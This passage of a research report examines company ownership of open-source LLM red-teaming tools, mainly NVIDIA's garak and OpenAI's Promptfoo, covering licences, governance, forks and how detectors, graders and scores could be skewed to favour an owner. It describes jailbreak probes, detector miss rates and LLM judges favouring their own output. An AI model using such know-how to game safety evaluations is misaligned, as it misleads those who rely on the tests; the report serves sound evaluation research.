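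There may be too few takeovers of safety tools for a study of them alone to be convincing. If 80% of the tools taken over by companies and 60% of similar tools that weren't taken over survived for three years, researchers would need about 80 tools in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Garak, Promptfoo and LLM Guard are only three cases. A study would probably have to include takeovers of all kinds of open-source software and then check whether the safety tools among them followed the same pattern.

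Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for company takeovers, though the literature is large enough that one could have gone unnoticed. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers 92 papers on companies in open source alone.

The closest known study, *Measuring the Invisible* (2026), examines projects funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which uses public money to pay for work on important open-source software. The researchers used each project's earlier record to estimate how it would have developed without the grant. Work on funded projects went faster than this estimate, although the researchers consider the size of the gain uncertain. The numbers of contributors, releases and closed issues did not change significantly, so the extra activity seems to have come from existing contributors.

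A company takeover could have different effects from a grant, because a company usually brings its own engineers and takes control of the repository, while a grant leaves the existing maintainers in charge. The company's engineers should increase the number of maintainers at first. If the pattern seen in the application servers and OpenStack holds, company control may also discourage the outside contributors who would be needed if those engineers left.

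## Licences and governance documents as evidence on openness

The studies of JBoss and OpenStack suggest that outsiders often take less part when one company controls a project. Licences and project rules show what outsiders are entitled to, which matters most if they later disagree with the company. Somebody who relies on a safety tool can look there for answers to three questions:

- May I use the code and change it?
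- Can I influence what the project does?
- Could I leave with a copy that works?

People often call a tool open because of its licence. In September 2024, Derczynski told the IT University of Copenhagen that garak was "entirely open-source". That was correct, but the term describes the conditions on which people receive the code. A company can publish code under an open-source licence and still refuse every change that outsiders propose.

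### garak changed its licence before NVIDIA arrived

garak began under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which is a copyleft licence. Anyone may use, change or sell GPL code, but whoever distributes a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. The package page for garak 0.9, the first release, has the notice "© GPLv3 2023 Leon Derczynski". The notice was the same in garak 0.9.0.6.post1, which came out on 25 July 2023. One day later, garak 0.9.0.post4 had a notice for the permissive Apache 2.0 licence instead. Both dates come from piwheels, a service that rebuilds Python packages for a small computer called the Raspberry Pi.

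Derczynski doesn't seem to have given a public reason for the licence change, but many companies avoid GPL code, and Derczynski wanted companies' security teams to use the scanner. NVIDIA probably didn't ask for the change, since the first trace of its staff in the project dates from five months later and the repository moved almost 16 months later. Ecosyste.ms listed garak under the Apache licence in March 2024, while the repository was still in Derczynski's account. Job talks could have started privately by July 2023, but the wish to reach company users is a simpler explanation.

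Changing a licence like the GPL requires permission from everyone who owns copyright in the code. passt (2023), a networking program, moved from one copyleft licence to another with written permission from all its current and past contributors. If one of them had refused, the others would have had to remove or rewrite that person's code. garak was eleven weeks old when its licence changed, so Derczynski had few people to ask, if any. By November 2026 it had 99 contributors, and asking all of them would have been much harder.

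### What a company may do under Apache that the GPL forbids

Suppose a security firm adds 50 attacks of its own to garak and sells the result to banks as installable software. Under the GPL, the firm would have to offer each bank the source code of the whole scanner, including the new attacks, and any bank could pass that code on. Under Apache, the firm can keep its additions secret and sell the program on its own terms. It only has to include a copy of the Apache licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files it has changed.

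The difference is smaller if the firm runs the scanner on its own servers and sells the reports. The GPL wouldn't oblige it to publish anything, because its customers never receive the program. A stricter version, the Affero GPL (AGPL), also covers people who use a modified program over a network. The start-up called Garak sells a hosted service, so the original licence might not have restricted it much.

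The Apache licence therefore lets companies profit from garak without contributing anything back, but it can also widen use. NVIDIA says companies have built products on the scanner but doesn't name them. One public example is 0din's *Scanner*, a platform for testing AI systems that includes 179 probes from garak's library. Scanner is itself open source, so its developers might have been able to use garak under the GPL too. A company that rejected garak under the GPL in June 2023 and adopted it after the change would be better evidence that the Apache licence widened use, but nobody seems to have reported one. The GPL period lasted only six weeks, so few companies had time to consider it.

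### What contributors sign

Contributors to garak must sign off every commit with a line giving their name and email address, according to NVIDIA's *Contributing to garak*. By convention, a sign-off refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* describes as a short certification that each developer makes when contributing code. Developers confirm that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, either because they wrote it or because somebody else released it on suitable terms.

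An older garak guide, which survives in an unofficial mirror, asked newcomers to sign a "CA/DCO", or "contributor agreement/developer certificate of origin". This blurs two different documents, but the guide described the text as the one the Linux Foundation uses. The current official guide requires a DCO sign-off and doesn't mention a separate contributor agreement. NVIDIA's *DCO and Licensing* likewise requires a DCO sign-off for Dynamo, another NVIDIA project under the Apache licence.

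A contributor licence agreement (CLA) can give a company broad rights over contributed code, often including the right to issue it under different terms. The sample *Individual Contributor License Agreement (CLA)* from py-launch-blueprint, a small Python project, covers contributions to any product that the project's owners have or manage.

In *The Developer Certificate of Origin is Not a Contributor License Agreement*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2021) explains that besides the code, a user needs the licence terms, evidence that somebody applied them to the code, and evidence that this person had the legal power to do so. A Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) helps with that evidence, but it doesn't give the company that runs the project any special rights.

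How much this matters depends on the project's licence:

| Project's licence | Contributors sign only a DCO | Contributors also give the company broad relicensing rights |
|---|---|---|
| GPL | The company needs each outside contributor's permission to sell a closed version | The company can sell a closed version, but nobody else can |
| Apache 2.0 | Anyone can sell a closed version, including the company | Anyone can still sell a closed version; the company gains a little extra freedom |

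garak belongs in the lower middle cell. NVIDIA and an outside contributor have the same rights to use each other's code, which is fairer than a CLA on a GPL project. But NVIDIA could also close the next version without asking anyone. If garak had stayed under the GPL with only a DCO, every outside contributor could have blocked the use of their own code in a closed version. Derczynski's licence change removed that obstacle long before NVIDIA controlled the repository.

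The copyright line on NVIDIA's package page still names Derczynski, but the footer of NVIDIA's documentation reads "Copyright 2023-2026, NVIDIA Corporation". Neither notice is likely to name every owner, since outside contributors or their employers keep the copyright in what they wrote. The Apache licence gives users the same rights whoever the owners are.

### NVIDIA decides what goes into garak

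Under garak's contribution guide, a contributor copies the repository, writes the code and tests for a change, checks that all of garak's tests pass, and sends a pull request. The maintainers promise to review "almost all" pull requests, to develop in the open, and to treat the public repository as the authoritative one. The last two promises are valuable because some companies develop their tools in private and publish a copy from time to time, so outsiders work on old code.

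The guide is less useful to somebody who disagrees with the maintainers. It describes garak as a security toolkit rather than one for content safety or bias, and as a tool for discovering weaknesses rather than benchmarking models. If a researcher offered a probe to check whether a model marks down job applicants with foreign names, the maintainers could reasonably decline it as a bias test, or accept it because garak already has probes for slurs and toxic text. The guide doesn't explain how the researcher could appeal if they declined it.

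In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms found a code-owners file, a contribution guide and a security policy in garak's repository, but no governance file, roadmap or code of conduct. A code-owners file lists the people GitHub asks to review changes to each part of the code. It doesn't cover how a regular contributor could join that list, or what would happen to the project if NVIDIA withdrew its staff. NVIDIA may have added a governance file since then, but garak's current documentation has four pages on extending and contributing to the tool and none on who makes decisions.

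Garak's lack of written governance may not be a loss compared with 2023, when Derczynski could decide everything alone. Most small projects have no written governance, and a project with one active developer hardly needs any. Garak needs it more now, because its maintainers answer to managers whom contributors never meet, and NVIDIA's plans for its own products could change what the maintainers have time for. With very little effort, NVIDIA could publish a page that names the people who can approve changes and explains how to become one of them.

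Outsiders have some practical influence because the maintainers accept some of their changes. If the maintainers reject a researcher's probe, the researcher can keep it as a private plugin and run it with the official scanner. This is much less work than maintaining a fork, but other users won't get the probe by default.

### Companies that closed an open project

Users of a company's open tool sometimes fear that the company will wait until they depend on it and then change the licence. This has happened to several well-known projects.

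Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, changed hands much as garak did. Salvatore Sanfilippo started it in 2009. The company now called Redis hired him in 2015, later acquired the rights to the name, and took over leadership when he stepped back in 2020. In March 2024 the company announced that versions from 7.4 onwards would no longer have the permissive BSD licence. Willison notes in *Redis Adopts Dual Source-Available Licensing* that more than 700 people had contributed by then. The company didn't need their consent, because the BSD licence, like the Apache licence, allows new versions under other terms.

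Redis's new licence terms mainly affected cloud companies, which could no longer sell Redis as a service unless they published the code for the whole service or made a separate deal. Just over a week later, the Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of the last BSD version with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. In May 2025 Redis added the AGPL as an option, which made new versions open source again. By then, many of its users and developers had moved to Valkey.

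HashiCorp did something similar in August 2023 with Terraform, a program that sets up cloud servers from written instructions. Terraform had a mild copyleft licence, but contributors had signed a CLA that gave HashiCorp the right to change the terms. It chose the Business Source License (BSL). HashiCorp's version lets people read and change the code but not use it in products that compete with the company's own. Several competitors forked the last open version as OpenTofu, placed it with the Linux Foundation, and pledged to pay for more than a dozen engineers.

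At least one safety tool has also moved to a more restrictive licence. In January 2024 the London company Seldon moved Alibi, a library it had written to explain the predictions of machine-learning models, from the Apache licence to the BSL. Researchers could still experiment with new versions for free, but a bank using them to explain every loan decision in its live system would need a paid licence. Under the BSL, each version becomes open source after four years at most. No fork with support comparable to Valkey's seems to have followed, perhaps because Alibi had fewer users and they could switch to alternatives such as SHAP.

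Alibi's case suggests that the forks of Redis and Terraform are a poor guide to what would happen to a safety tool, because few safety tools have users with as much money at stake. Amazon and Google were making money from Redis, and OpenTofu's backers had built their businesses on Terraform, so they could justify hiring engineers. Seldon didn't take Alibi over from an academic, however, so the case isn't an example of a failed handoff.

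NVIDIA also has less reason to close garak than Redis or HashiCorp had to close their projects. Redis and HashiCorp sold the software itself and were losing business to companies that offered it more cheaply, whereas NVIDIA mostly sells chips. It would be easier for NVIDIA to put its best new attacks into a paid product and let the free scanner fall behind, which no licence prevents. LLM Guard still had a permissive licence when its owner archived it, so its users kept their legal rights to the code but lost the owner's maintenance. Promptfoo's promise to keep its current licence likewise does not guarantee that the open-source tool will be maintained.

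### What a fork of garak would need

If NVIDIA closed garak, the versions already published would stay open source. The Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms, so a new licence could cover only later versions. Similarly, the GPL version from 25 July 2023 is still on PyPI with its old licence notice. NVIDIA could delete its repository, but developers could continue from any recent fork.

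A copy of garak's repository isn't quite a complete scanner, because the developers keep large files, such as models and text collections, on sites like Hugging Face. The small model behind garak's attack generator is one of these files. Anyone who wanted a safe copy would have to download them too and check their licences, which may differ from garak's. A fork on GitHub also starts without the original's bug reports and discussions.

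The fork would probably also need a new name, because the Apache licence doesn't include the right to use a project's name as a brand. As with Gymnasium, users would have to find and install a different package.

Adding new attacks would be the largest continuing task for a fork. At garak's recent rate of growth, a fork that added none would be 24 to 36 probes behind after a year. While NVIDIA's version stays open, the fork's developers can copy its new probes. If NVIDIA closed its version, they would have to write their own and also repair the connections to models as providers changed them. The fork would also lose any free computing time that NVIDIA gives its own developers for testing.

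The fork's developers could publish their new work under version 3 of the GPL, which allows them to include Apache-licensed code. NVIDIA could not then put their improvements into a closed product that it distributes. But this might deter the companies that sell products based on garak, which are the most likely to pay for the engineers.

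## Evidence on whether an owner biases a safety tool

The right to fork garak protects users if NVIDIA closes the scanner, but it doesn't help them notice if the scanner stays open and starts to favour NVIDIA's products. A safety tool is neutral if its coverage, scoring and priorities don't favour its owner's products. There is no direct evidence that NVIDIA has biased garak, or that OpenAI has biased Promptfoo. But nobody seems to have published a test for such bias, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

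Neutrality has several parts, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Part of neutrality | Possible sign of bias |
|---|---|
| Systems the tool can test | Connections to rivals' models disappear or stop working |
| Failures it looks for | The tool lacks attacks that work on the owner's products |
| Scoring | The tool misses more of the owner's failures than of its rivals' |
| Access to results | The owner can see how rivals' models did in customers' tests |
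| Outside trust | Competitors and independent researchers stop using the tool |

### What garak tests

Garak doesn't test NVIDIA's chips. The products that could gain from a biased garak are NVIDIA's own language models and its NeMo Guardrails toolkit.

Garak's list of supported services shows no favouritism towards NVIDIA. The scanner's package page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock, Mistral, Cohere and IBM as well as NVIDIA's own NIM service. Users can also connect garak to almost any system that takes requests over the web, so they could still test a rival's model if NVIDIA removed the ready-made connection. It would be harder to notice if NVIDIA kept a rival's connection but neglected it. Researchers could check for this by timing how long each connection stays broken after a provider changes its service, and comparing NIM with the rest.

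NVIDIA doesn't say who wrote the rule that limits garak to security and excludes content safety and social bias, or when. The wording probably dates from autumn 2024, because the notes for release 0.10.0 list a clearer statement of the project's scope. NVIDIA employed the main developers by then, but Derczynski may have intended the same limit from the start, since garak began as a security tool.

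The limit doesn't obviously help NVIDIA, since other companies' models might also fail the tests it leaves out.

NeMo Guardrails creates a more serious conflict of interest. Brokman and colleagues point out that garak can scan a model with and without Guardrails. A company might use the two results to decide whether to adopt Guardrails. If the Guardrails team, which helps to lead garak, mostly added attacks that Guardrails already blocks, Guardrails would look better than it is. There is no sign that this has happened, and the team has a good reason to add attacks that get past Guardrails, because they show its developers what to fix.

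Outsiders can look for gaps in garak's attacks because its developers tag each probe with the risks it covers. The tags come from lists such as the ten main risks for language-model applications published by OWASP, a security nonprofit. Outsiders could see that a listed risk had no working probe, but they would find it much harder to notice that a category with 20 probes lacked the one attack that works on NVIDIA's models.

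### How a score can favour one model

In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity. They explain that the probes don't share a common scale, so comparing scores from different probes is meaningless. The page still links to Derczynski's old repository, so this warning probably predates the move to NVIDIA's account. But the warning doesn't rule out comparing two models on the same probe, which is the comparison a biased owner would want to influence.

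Scoring can unintentionally favour one company. Suppose two models each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests and comply with the other ten. Suppose also that a detector like MitigationBypass, which counts unfamiliar refusals as successful attacks, recognises 88 of the first model's refusals but only 72 of the second's. It would report failure rates of 12% and 28% for two equally safe models. Garak's developers could cause such a gap just by testing a detector mostly on NVIDIA's models.

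garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how the developers test detectors against replies that people have already labelled. If they published the results separately for each company's models, users could see a gap like this one. Garak also reports a confidence interval, which is a range that allows for chance. According to garak's *Reporting*, the calculation assumes a perfect detector whenever no measurements of the detector are available. A narrow range can therefore surround a badly wrong figure.

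Garak also grades each result relative to other recently tested models:

Z-score = (target's pass rate − average pass rate of the reference models) ÷ spread of their pass rates

A target that passes 80% of attempts scores +1 if the reference models average 70% with a spread of 10 points. If NVIDIA swapped in weaker reference models that averaged 60% with the same spread, the target's score would rise to +2. This could make a poor model look acceptable, but it couldn't put NVIDIA's model ahead of a rival's, because every other target's score on that probe would also rise by one. The garak documentation allows at most two reference models from any provider and points readers to the current list, so outsiders can check for such a swap.

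An owner could also make its own model look safer by choosing which figure to advertise. For example, two models might each give a bad reply 20% of the time. One gives a single bad reply in five tries to every prompt, while the other gives five bad replies to one prompt in five and none to the rest. Garak prints two figures for each model. Its usual success rate is 20% for both models. Its newer measure, hit@5, is the share of prompts that got a bad reply at least once in five tries, which is 100% for the first model and 20% for the second.

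The single risk score that garak can calculate for a whole scan, which its developers call rough in garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, carries a similar risk. Any such score depends on how much weight each kind of failure gets. An owner could improve its models' ranking by giving more weight to attacks those models resist, without changing any probe or detector.

### Two outside tests found large errors but did not look for bias

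Researchers at Fujitsu, which owns none of the tools involved, have tested garak's accuracy twice. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four models: Cohere's Command R, Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used about 5,000 prompts and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to measure how often each scanner misjudged an attack.

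All four scanners made notable errors. Garak's worst margin of error was 26%, which Brokman and colleagues equate to missing or misjudging 37% of successful attacks. In one case, garak's detector made a mistake because it checked for "ANTI-DAN:" and the output lacked the colon. PyRIT, which uses a language model as its grader, was the most reliable.

Garak's errors also varied with the model being tested. For attacks that exploit prejudices about groups such as religions, the margin of error was 26.4% on Command R and 13.2% on GPT-4o. This difference may be due to chance rather than unequal treatment of the two companies, because the roughly 1,000 labels cover ten groups of attacks on four models, or about 25 replies for each combination.

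None of the four targets came from NVIDIA, so this test couldn't have found a bias towards NVIDIA's models. But it did include a scanner, CyberSecEval, and a model, Llama, that both came from Meta. The table compares how often jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) succeeded against Llama with the average for the other three models.

| Scanner | Llama 3 8B | Average of the other three models | Llama's advantage |
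|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval (Meta) | 45% | 49% | 4 points |
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | 7% | 16% | 9 points |
| Giskard | 10% | 27% | 17 points |
| garak | 39% | 62% | 23 points |

Llama's advantage was smaller on Meta's scanner than on the other three, whereas it should have been unusually large there if Meta had tilted the scanner towards Llama. This is weak evidence against favouritism, because each scanner used different prompts and the scores contain errors of several points. But it is the closest thing to a published check on owner bias in this kind of tool.

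The newer test is a more useful template for a study of bias. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against models from Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI and collected about 23,000 replies. It graded each reply twice, once with garak's own detectors and once with Grok 4.1, a language model from xAI. Any difference between the two sets of grades therefore had to come from the grading method.

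Garak's detectors and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the replies in six. To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 grade the replies in those 22 categories. The detectors agreed with its grades 72% of the time, and Grok did 89% of the time. In Misleading, a misinformation category, the detectors agreed with its grades 2% of the time. The detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than Grok did in four categories, so replacing every detector with a language model would make some scores worse.

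GPT-5.2 is an imperfect judge, partly because one of the three target models, GPT-5-mini, came from the same company. Its judgements matched human ones on 93% of a sample of 200 replies, but the human judgements were made by Erez, the lead researcher.

This test didn't include an NVIDIA model either. An inaccurate scanner isn't necessarily biased, because its mistakes may hurt every company equally. But with errors this large, a bias of five or ten points could go unnoticed for years.

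### OpenAI's models often grade the tests in Promptfoo

Promptfoo often uses a language model to decide whether a reply passes, and its owner now sells some of the most widely used language models. Promptfoo's documentation is inconsistent about which of these models does the grading. The page *Model-graded metrics* names GPT-6 Sol as the built-in OpenAI grader, while *LLM Rubric* and *About the Grader*, which covers security scans, name the older GPT-5.

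The default grader also depends on which companies' API keys the user has. With only an Anthropic key, it is Claude Sonnet 5, and with only a Google key, it is a Gemini model. But a team comparing GPT with Claude needs keys from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The documentation lists OpenAI first and elsewhere calls GPT-5 the default, so an OpenAI model probably grades that comparison unless the team chooses another grader.

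OpenAI didn't introduce this arrangement. An old copy of Promptfoo's documentation, whose examples use GPT-3.5, already lists GPT-4 as the default grader for everyone. The current rules are more even-handed. Still, defaulting to an OpenAI model creates a conflict of interest once OpenAI owns the tool, though it was only a convenience when Promptfoo was an independent start-up.

A model tested in Promptfoo can also be used to grade its own output. This happens if a user names the model in the `defaultTest.provider` setting and doesn't choose a grader. Choosing one with the `--grader` option prevents this in ordinary tests. For security scans, the documentation recommends listing the target separately and naming the grader in its own setting.

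How much this matters depends on whether models favour their own output. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many do, but not all. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated their own answers with how other models rated them. On one standard set of questions, the bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers far too low. Large models favoured their own answers less when they could see who had written each one, while small models favoured theirs more. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) likewise found that labels could shift a grader's verdict in either direction.

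A grader that gives its own work a high mark may be biased, or the work may be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) criticises earlier research for failing to separate these explanations. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) looked at open-ended tasks, which have no agreed right answer to check a grader against, and tried to reduce the bias by changing the style of the answers and the data used late in training.

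Safety tests may leave less room for favouritism, because many of them check for something narrow. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested whether AI search agents would repeat claims from an unreliable website. Graders from several companies judged the same 500 replies and put the share of successful attacks between 45.0% and 47.6%. The graders used a checklist, which probably helped them agree. Favouritism is therefore less of a concern for a Promptfoo user who asks "Did the reply reveal the password?" than for one who asks "Is this answer helpful and responsible?" In both cases, it is safer to use a grader from a company whose models aren't in the comparison.

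### Who can see the results

Garak's report files stay on the user's computer, and an auditor can use them to regrade the replies. Some detectors send replies to an outside service, and the company that hosts the target model necessarily receives the attacks. NVIDIA therefore receives them if the user scans a model on one of its hosted services. NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Privacy* lists the parts of its NeMo software that report usage data to the company. Garak isn't among them, and the data they report doesn't include prompts or replies.

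Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains that, by default, Promptfoo's servers write the attacks and grade the results for anyone without an OpenAI key or a ChatGPT login. Those servers receive the prompt, the target's reply and the grading criteria. A bank that tests a Claude-based assistant this way shows Claude's failures to a company that OpenAI owns. If the bank uses an OpenAI key, the same material goes through its OpenAI account instead.

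The bank can avoid this by choosing a grader from another company or running one on its own machines. But some attacks, including those for social bias and harmful content, can only be generated on Promptfoo's servers. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used customers' results against a competitor, though a competitor might reasonably prefer not to depend on OpenAI's restraint.

NVIDIA may soon own Hugging Face, which hosts some of garak's larger files and is where many users find the models they want to scan. Huang, who runs NVIDIA, announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (*NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026), and there is no report that it has closed early.

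Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer and that users wouldn't need NVIDIA's chips, which are the main worry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, notes that Hugging Face also supports hardware that competes with NVIDIA's, and that its neutrality is a big reason why 18 million developers use it. Huang's promises, like NVIDIA's promise to keep backing garak, have no end date and no outside body to enforce them.

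The practical risk for garak is that a detector's scores could change without any change to garak's code. Some detectors are small models that garak downloads, and if someone replaced one of these files on Hugging Face, the same reply could get a different score the next day. This could happen under any owner, and the usual precaution is to record the exact version of each file and keep a copy. After the purchase, though, NVIDIA would control both garak and Hugging Face, which hosts some of garak's files and many of the models people scan, including more than 500 of NVIDIA's own.

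### What research on drug trials suggests

Outsiders seem to trust garak. *Don't Drive Blind*, from the software company Red Hat, teaches developers to use it, and Fujitsu's researchers chose it for their second study. But people can trust a tool that has never been tested for bias. Anthropic gave Petri away partly because it expected outsiders to doubt a test that its maker also had to pass.

Medical researchers have studied this problem for much longer, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a review of 48 studies by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review found that industry-funded research was more likely to report that a treatment worked and less likely to find harms. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*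 reports that a 2017 update, which drew on 75 studies and more than 8,000 trials, reached similar results.

The degree of industry involvement may also matter. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. This doesn't prove that sponsors distorted the results, because companies may fully fund a trial only when they expect the drug to work. But it suggests that sponsors can influence results without faking data, through ordinary choices such as what to study.

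The comparison with drug trials is limited because anyone can rerun an open-source scanner, so a company that rigged a detector would leave the proof in public. Repeating a large drug trial takes years and hundreds of patients, whereas the replies for one of Erez and colleagues' garak scans cost about $15. Only five of the 409 industry-backed trials simply made their data available to others, while garak saves every prompt and reply.

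But if the developers left out an attack that works on NVIDIA's models, rerunning the scan won't reveal the omission.

### A test that would settle the question

The most direct test would be to score the same replies with garak releases from before and after NVIDIA's involvement. Good choices would be the July 2023 version from before NVIDIA's involvement, version 0.10.0 from just before the repository moved, and the recent version 0.18.0.

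Researchers would choose several models from NVIDIA and several similar ones from its rivals. They should download and keep copies of the models so that no provider can withdraw one partway through the study. They would send every model the same prompts, save the replies, and run the detectors from each garak release on those saved replies.

People who don't know which model wrote each reply would also grade the replies. The researchers would first have to remove company names and phrases in which a model identifies itself. Any language models that help with the grading should come from companies with no model in the test.

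These invented results show what bias would look like:

| Share of attacks counted as successful | NVIDIA's models | Rivals' models |
|---|---|---|
| People who don't know the source | 20% | 20% |
| Garak before NVIDIA's involvement | 24% | 25% |
| Garak after | 15% | 24% |

The change in favour of NVIDIA is (15 − 24) − (24 − 25) = −8 points. The human grades are needed to interpret it. People found both groups equally vulnerable, so the newer release is missing some of NVIDIA's failures. If people had put NVIDIA's rate at 15%, the new detectors would instead have corrected an old mistake. With 100 replies from each group, an eight-point gap could easily be chance, but with 1,000 replies to different prompts it would be hard to explain that way.

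Fixed prompts can't show whether NVIDIA chose its new attacks unfairly, so the researchers would need a second comparison. Suppose independent testers write new attacks that work 30% of the time on both NVIDIA's models and rivals' models, while the probes added to garak since NVIDIA's involvement work 28% of the time on rivals' models but only 12% on NVIDIA's. Either the developers picked attacks that NVIDIA's models resist, or NVIDIA trained its models on garak's public probes. An NVIDIA model released before those probes existed could help separate the two explanations, because NVIDIA couldn't have trained it on them. If that model also resisted the probes unusually well, biased selection would be more likely.

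A small research group could do all this. Brokman and colleagues have already labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand, and Erez and colleagues have regraded saved replies from garak. Their studies did not include a set of NVIDIA models or an older release of the scanner.

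## How often companies take over academic safety tools

garak is the clearest known example of a company taking over an academic safety tool, but one example isn't enough to tell whether such takeovers are common or rare. Their frequency matters because bias in garak would be a bigger worry if companies also controlled many other scanners that began at universities.

The takeover rate is the share of tools started by academics or single authors that a company now controls. Calculating it requires a fixed list of such tools, chosen without regard to what happened to them later. Otherwise, the rate will depend on which takeovers the list's compilers had heard about.

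### Existing lists don't record changes of owner

No census of AI safety software seems to record both who started each tool and who maintains it now. The largest list, in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), has 390 tools for auditing AI systems. It gives the type of organisation behind each tool, such as a company or a university, but not any earlier owner. About half of the entries are standards, checklists and statements of principle, and only 98 had a GitHub repository.

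In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) looked only at software. Of the 61 fairness tools they analysed, 43% came from industry, 40% from academia and 17% from individuals. They judged a tool's origin partly by who owned the repository at the time of the study, so a tool that had moved from a university to a company could easily be counted as industry. Someone using the same method today might well conclude, wrongly, that garak began at NVIDIA.

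The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI is even less helpful. Its entry for garak describes the scanner as "managed and shared on github" and doesn't mention NVIDIA.

### A count of 21 tools finds no takeovers

The best available list for a small count of takeovers is by Owotogbe and colleagues, and covers 28 tools for testing how machine-learning models cope with hostile or unexpected input. They took 11 tools from an earlier comparison, then searched GitHub with 43 terms, inspected 334 candidates and kept 17 more. They chose tools by function, documentation and licence, so a later change of owner did not make a tool more likely to be included. They also published each tool's origin, last commit and repository address as of 21 January 2026.

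Their table lists 20 tools from academia, seven from industry and one from an individual, but the percentages in their text imply 22 academic tools and five industrial ones. All seven industrial tools in the table seem to have begun inside companies: two each at IBM and Microsoft, and one each at Intel, Baidu and Borealis AI, the research arm of the Royal Bank of Canada. The discrepancy therefore doesn't seem to come from company takeovers of academic tools, which the count is meant to find.

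That leaves 21 tools. The table below groups them by who holds the repository, judging by its address. For inactive tools, whose main code had not changed for 180 days, it also gives the year of the last commit.

| Holder of the repository | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | ASTRA-RL, SecML Malware, SecML-Torch | OpenAttack (2022), ARES 2.0, CleverHans and Graph Robustness Benchmark (2023), AiR-TK and Foolbox (2024), ByzFL, DeepRobust and TextAttack (2025) |
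| One person | None | DEEPSEC (2019), AutoAttack and Torchattacks (2023), Canary SEFI (2024), AI Robustness Platform and RobustVLM (2025) |
| An account in the name of the project or a group | None | Paddle-Adversarial-Toolbox and Robustness Gym (2021), TextFlint (2022) |
| Company | None | None |

Companies have taken over none of the 21 tools. There is also no sign that any moved to a nonprofit or that volunteers took any over, as they did with SHAP. Three are still active under the laboratories that hold them, and the other 18 are inactive.

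Some of the 18 may be updated again. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed no change to TextAttack after July 2024, but Owotogbe and colleagues date its last commit to 2025, so somebody probably updated it that spring or summer. Microsoft's Counterfit was also last updated in 2025, after a long gap. Neither was active by January 2026.

A project's own description doesn't reliably show whether it is being developed. CleverHans's front page still describes the library as "under continual development", although Ecosyste.ms recorded no commits in a one-year period.

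The search favoured popular repositories, which should have made takeovers easier to find, since companies want tools that people already use. But only three of the 28 tools on the list are of the newest kind, those for large language models. Two of these, Microsoft's PromptBench and Intel's LLMart, began in companies, so at most one academic tool on the list is a close match for garak. This is a weakness because companies may be more interested in tools for chatbots than for image classifiers.

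garak itself isn't on the list. Adding it would make the count 1 of 22, or about 5%, but that would be cheating, because the reason for adding it is that a company took it over. A fair correction would add every academic scanner for language models, including the ones nobody has heard of.

### How uncertain a small count is

Suppose somebody checks 60 academic tools and finds that companies have taken over three, or 5%. (These numbers are invented.) The simplest formula for a 95% range gives −0.5% to 10.5%, which can't be right because a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval works better for rare events:

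interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share (0.05), *n* is the number of tools (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 2% to 14%, so three takeovers are compatible with a true rate of one in 50 or one in eight. If the researcher had found 15 takeovers among 300 tools, also 5%, the interval would narrow to about 3% to 8%.

For the real count of 0 of 21, the interval runs from 0% to about 15%. Companies evidently don't take over academic robustness tools routinely, but a list this short might easily include no takeovers even if companies took over one tool in ten.

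The interval also accounts only for chance. It is valid only if the 21 tools are a random draw from all academic safety tools, which they aren't, and if every tool is classified correctly. In the invented example, misclassifying one tool would change the rate from 5% to 3% or 7%.

### What counts as a takeover

The answer also depends heavily on the definition. The next table applies four possible conditions to six well-known tools.

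| Tool | An academic began it and a company controls it | An academic or single engineer began it and a company controls it | A company hired a main author | It was in danger before the company arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear sign |
| Promptfoo | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aequitas | No | No | Yes | No clear sign |
| CleverHans | No | No | Yes | No clear sign |
| SHAP | No | No | Yes | No; the trouble came later |
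| AgentDojo | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No clear sign |

Companies took over one of the six tools under the strictest definition of control, two if single engineers count, and five if hiring an author is enough. The number falls to zero if the tool also had to be in danger beforehand. These totals can't be divided by the 21 in the earlier count to get a rate, because the six tools are well known partly for what happened to them.

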